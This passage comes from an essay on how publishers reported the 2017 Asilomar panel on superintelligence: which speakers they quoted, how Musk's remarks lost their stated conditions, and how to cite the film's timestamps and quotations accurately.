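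The article also calls the panel a "who's who" and says it took place in California. It doesn't mention that FLI organised the panel and chose the speakers, or that a quarter of the senior researchers in Etzioni's survey had answered "never". Agreement among nine chosen speakers cannot end a debate among thousands of researchers, but The Next Web could fairly have written that nine well-known people agreed that superintelligence was possible.

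The argument about the dangers continued. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding was "limited". The following March, Harris argued at a conference in Palm Springs that an arms race might not leave researchers enough time to build superintelligence safely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told him, "This is something you have made up," according to a recording that the New York Times obtained. These disputes were about how much to worry, so they don't disprove The Next Web's claim about whether machines will surpass people, but a reader who had seen "no longer a debate" would not have expected them.

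Near the end, The Next Web's article describes alarming headlines, including its own, as "the fast-food version of the actual conversations".

### Who passed the film on

Different publishers wanted different things from the film, and this affected which panellists they quoted.

| Publisher | Date | What the film was for | Panellists quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's website | January 2017 | A record of his appearances | None |
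| 33rd Square | February 2017 | News of the conference and the principles | Kurzweil |
| Big Think, first article | Undated | A general summary of the panel | Kurzweil, Harris, Musk |
| Big Think, second article | Undated | Musk's idea that people are already cyborgs | Musk |
| Marketing AI Institute | Undated | Lessons for marketers | Selman, Musk, one word from Bostrom |
| Trustless Computing Association | Undated | The case for international governance | Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hassabis, Musk |
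| The Next Web | November 2017 | An introduction to Hawking's views | None individually |
| Metz | June 2018 | A scene in the feud between Musk and Zuckerberg | Musk |

FLI published the film to publicise the conference and its principles. 33rd Square's article, which credits FLI as its source, helped by reprinting all 23 principles and telling readers where to sign them. Harris's page, *Superintelligence*, lists the film under "Debates", though the panel's best-known moment is everyone agreeing.

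Musk received by far the most attention. Big Think's two articles give eight timestamps for quotations in the film, and six of them are for Musk. None of the eight pages in the table quotes Russell, Tallinn or Chalmers from the stage, although another Big Think article quotes Chalmers on consciousness.

Summaries of Musk's remarks also left out conditions he had stated. According to Big Think's second article, he "sees the AI future as inevitable", but in its first article he names the end of civilisation as the alternative. Metz reports that Musk wanted a direct connection between brains and machines, then moves on to Neuralink without mentioning Musk's other condition for a good future, that anyone who wants AI can have it. The omission made sense in a story about what Musk did next, but it makes his answer sound more like a product plan than it was.

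Marketing AI Institute, whose readers mainly wanted to know how AI would affect their business, published the fullest and most careful description of the opening round. It told them about an opportunity: firms that develop the right systems first will gain a "compounding, first-mover advantage". Bostrom had used almost the same phrase on the panel to describe an obstacle to safety, because the advantage would make it so hard to get anyone to slow down.

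None of these articles gives a view count. A count would be only a rough guide to influence, because it wouldn't show how many viewers watched past the three-minute opening round. There is little evidence in print that anyone made much use of the footage between 2023 and 2026. Journalists had less need of it by then, since Musk and Hassabis were both commenting regularly on much more capable systems.

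### How to cite the panel

A writer who quotes the panel should give the time in the film. A footnote in Dafoe's research agenda, for example, gives 2:52:59 as the time of a remark by Eric Schmidt at another conference. Without it, a reader would have to search almost three hours of video. Big Think's times are a useful index to the Asilomar film, although they may not match a shortened or re-edited copy.

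| Time | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 to about 3:00 | All nine | The quick opening questions |
| 5:00 | Kurzweil | People will recognise human-level AI only afterwards |
| 16:25 | Harris | The false comfort of a distant date |
| 33:15 | Musk | What kind of world to aim for |
| 33:56 | Musk | People as cyborgs |
| 35:05 | Musk | A faster link to the brain |
| 36:38 | Musk | A more equal society |
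| 51:30 to 51:47 | Musk | His two conditions and the Acton quotation |

The question belongs in the citation as well, because a bare "yes" or "years" is easy to misread without it. Published accounts disagree about the wording of some questions, so it is safest to take the question from the recording too.

It is better to quote the full sentence, especially if it contains an "if" or an "as long as". At 51:47 Musk says "I think the future will be good". On its own, this sounds like simple optimism, but in the same sentence he makes it depend on wide access to AI and a faster way of communicating with it. Speech has no full stops, so the same words can be punctuated differently. Guerreschi puts a full stop between Hassabis's remarks about scale and about governments, where Dafoe's slide has only a comma. It is therefore better to continue the quotation until the speaker has finished giving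 the reason or condition.

A writer who cannot check the film should name the person who wrote the words down. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Patrick Lin says "I'm paraphrasing" before giving Kurzweil's point about perfect AI. The interview prints the paraphrase in quotation marks, so a writer could easily copy it as Kurzweil's own words. An indirect report is often better. "Hassabis thought that coordination would be hard once governments were involved" fits every version of his remark, whether or not he said "it seems".

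Quotations from the panels need a date, because a remark from 2017 may not be what the speaker thinks now. In January 2017 Hassabis talked about a race he wanted to avoid. In February 2025 he told Axios that there seemed to be less international cooperation, with climate as his example, and that this "doesn't bode well". In June 2026 Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and thought AGI was just around the corner.
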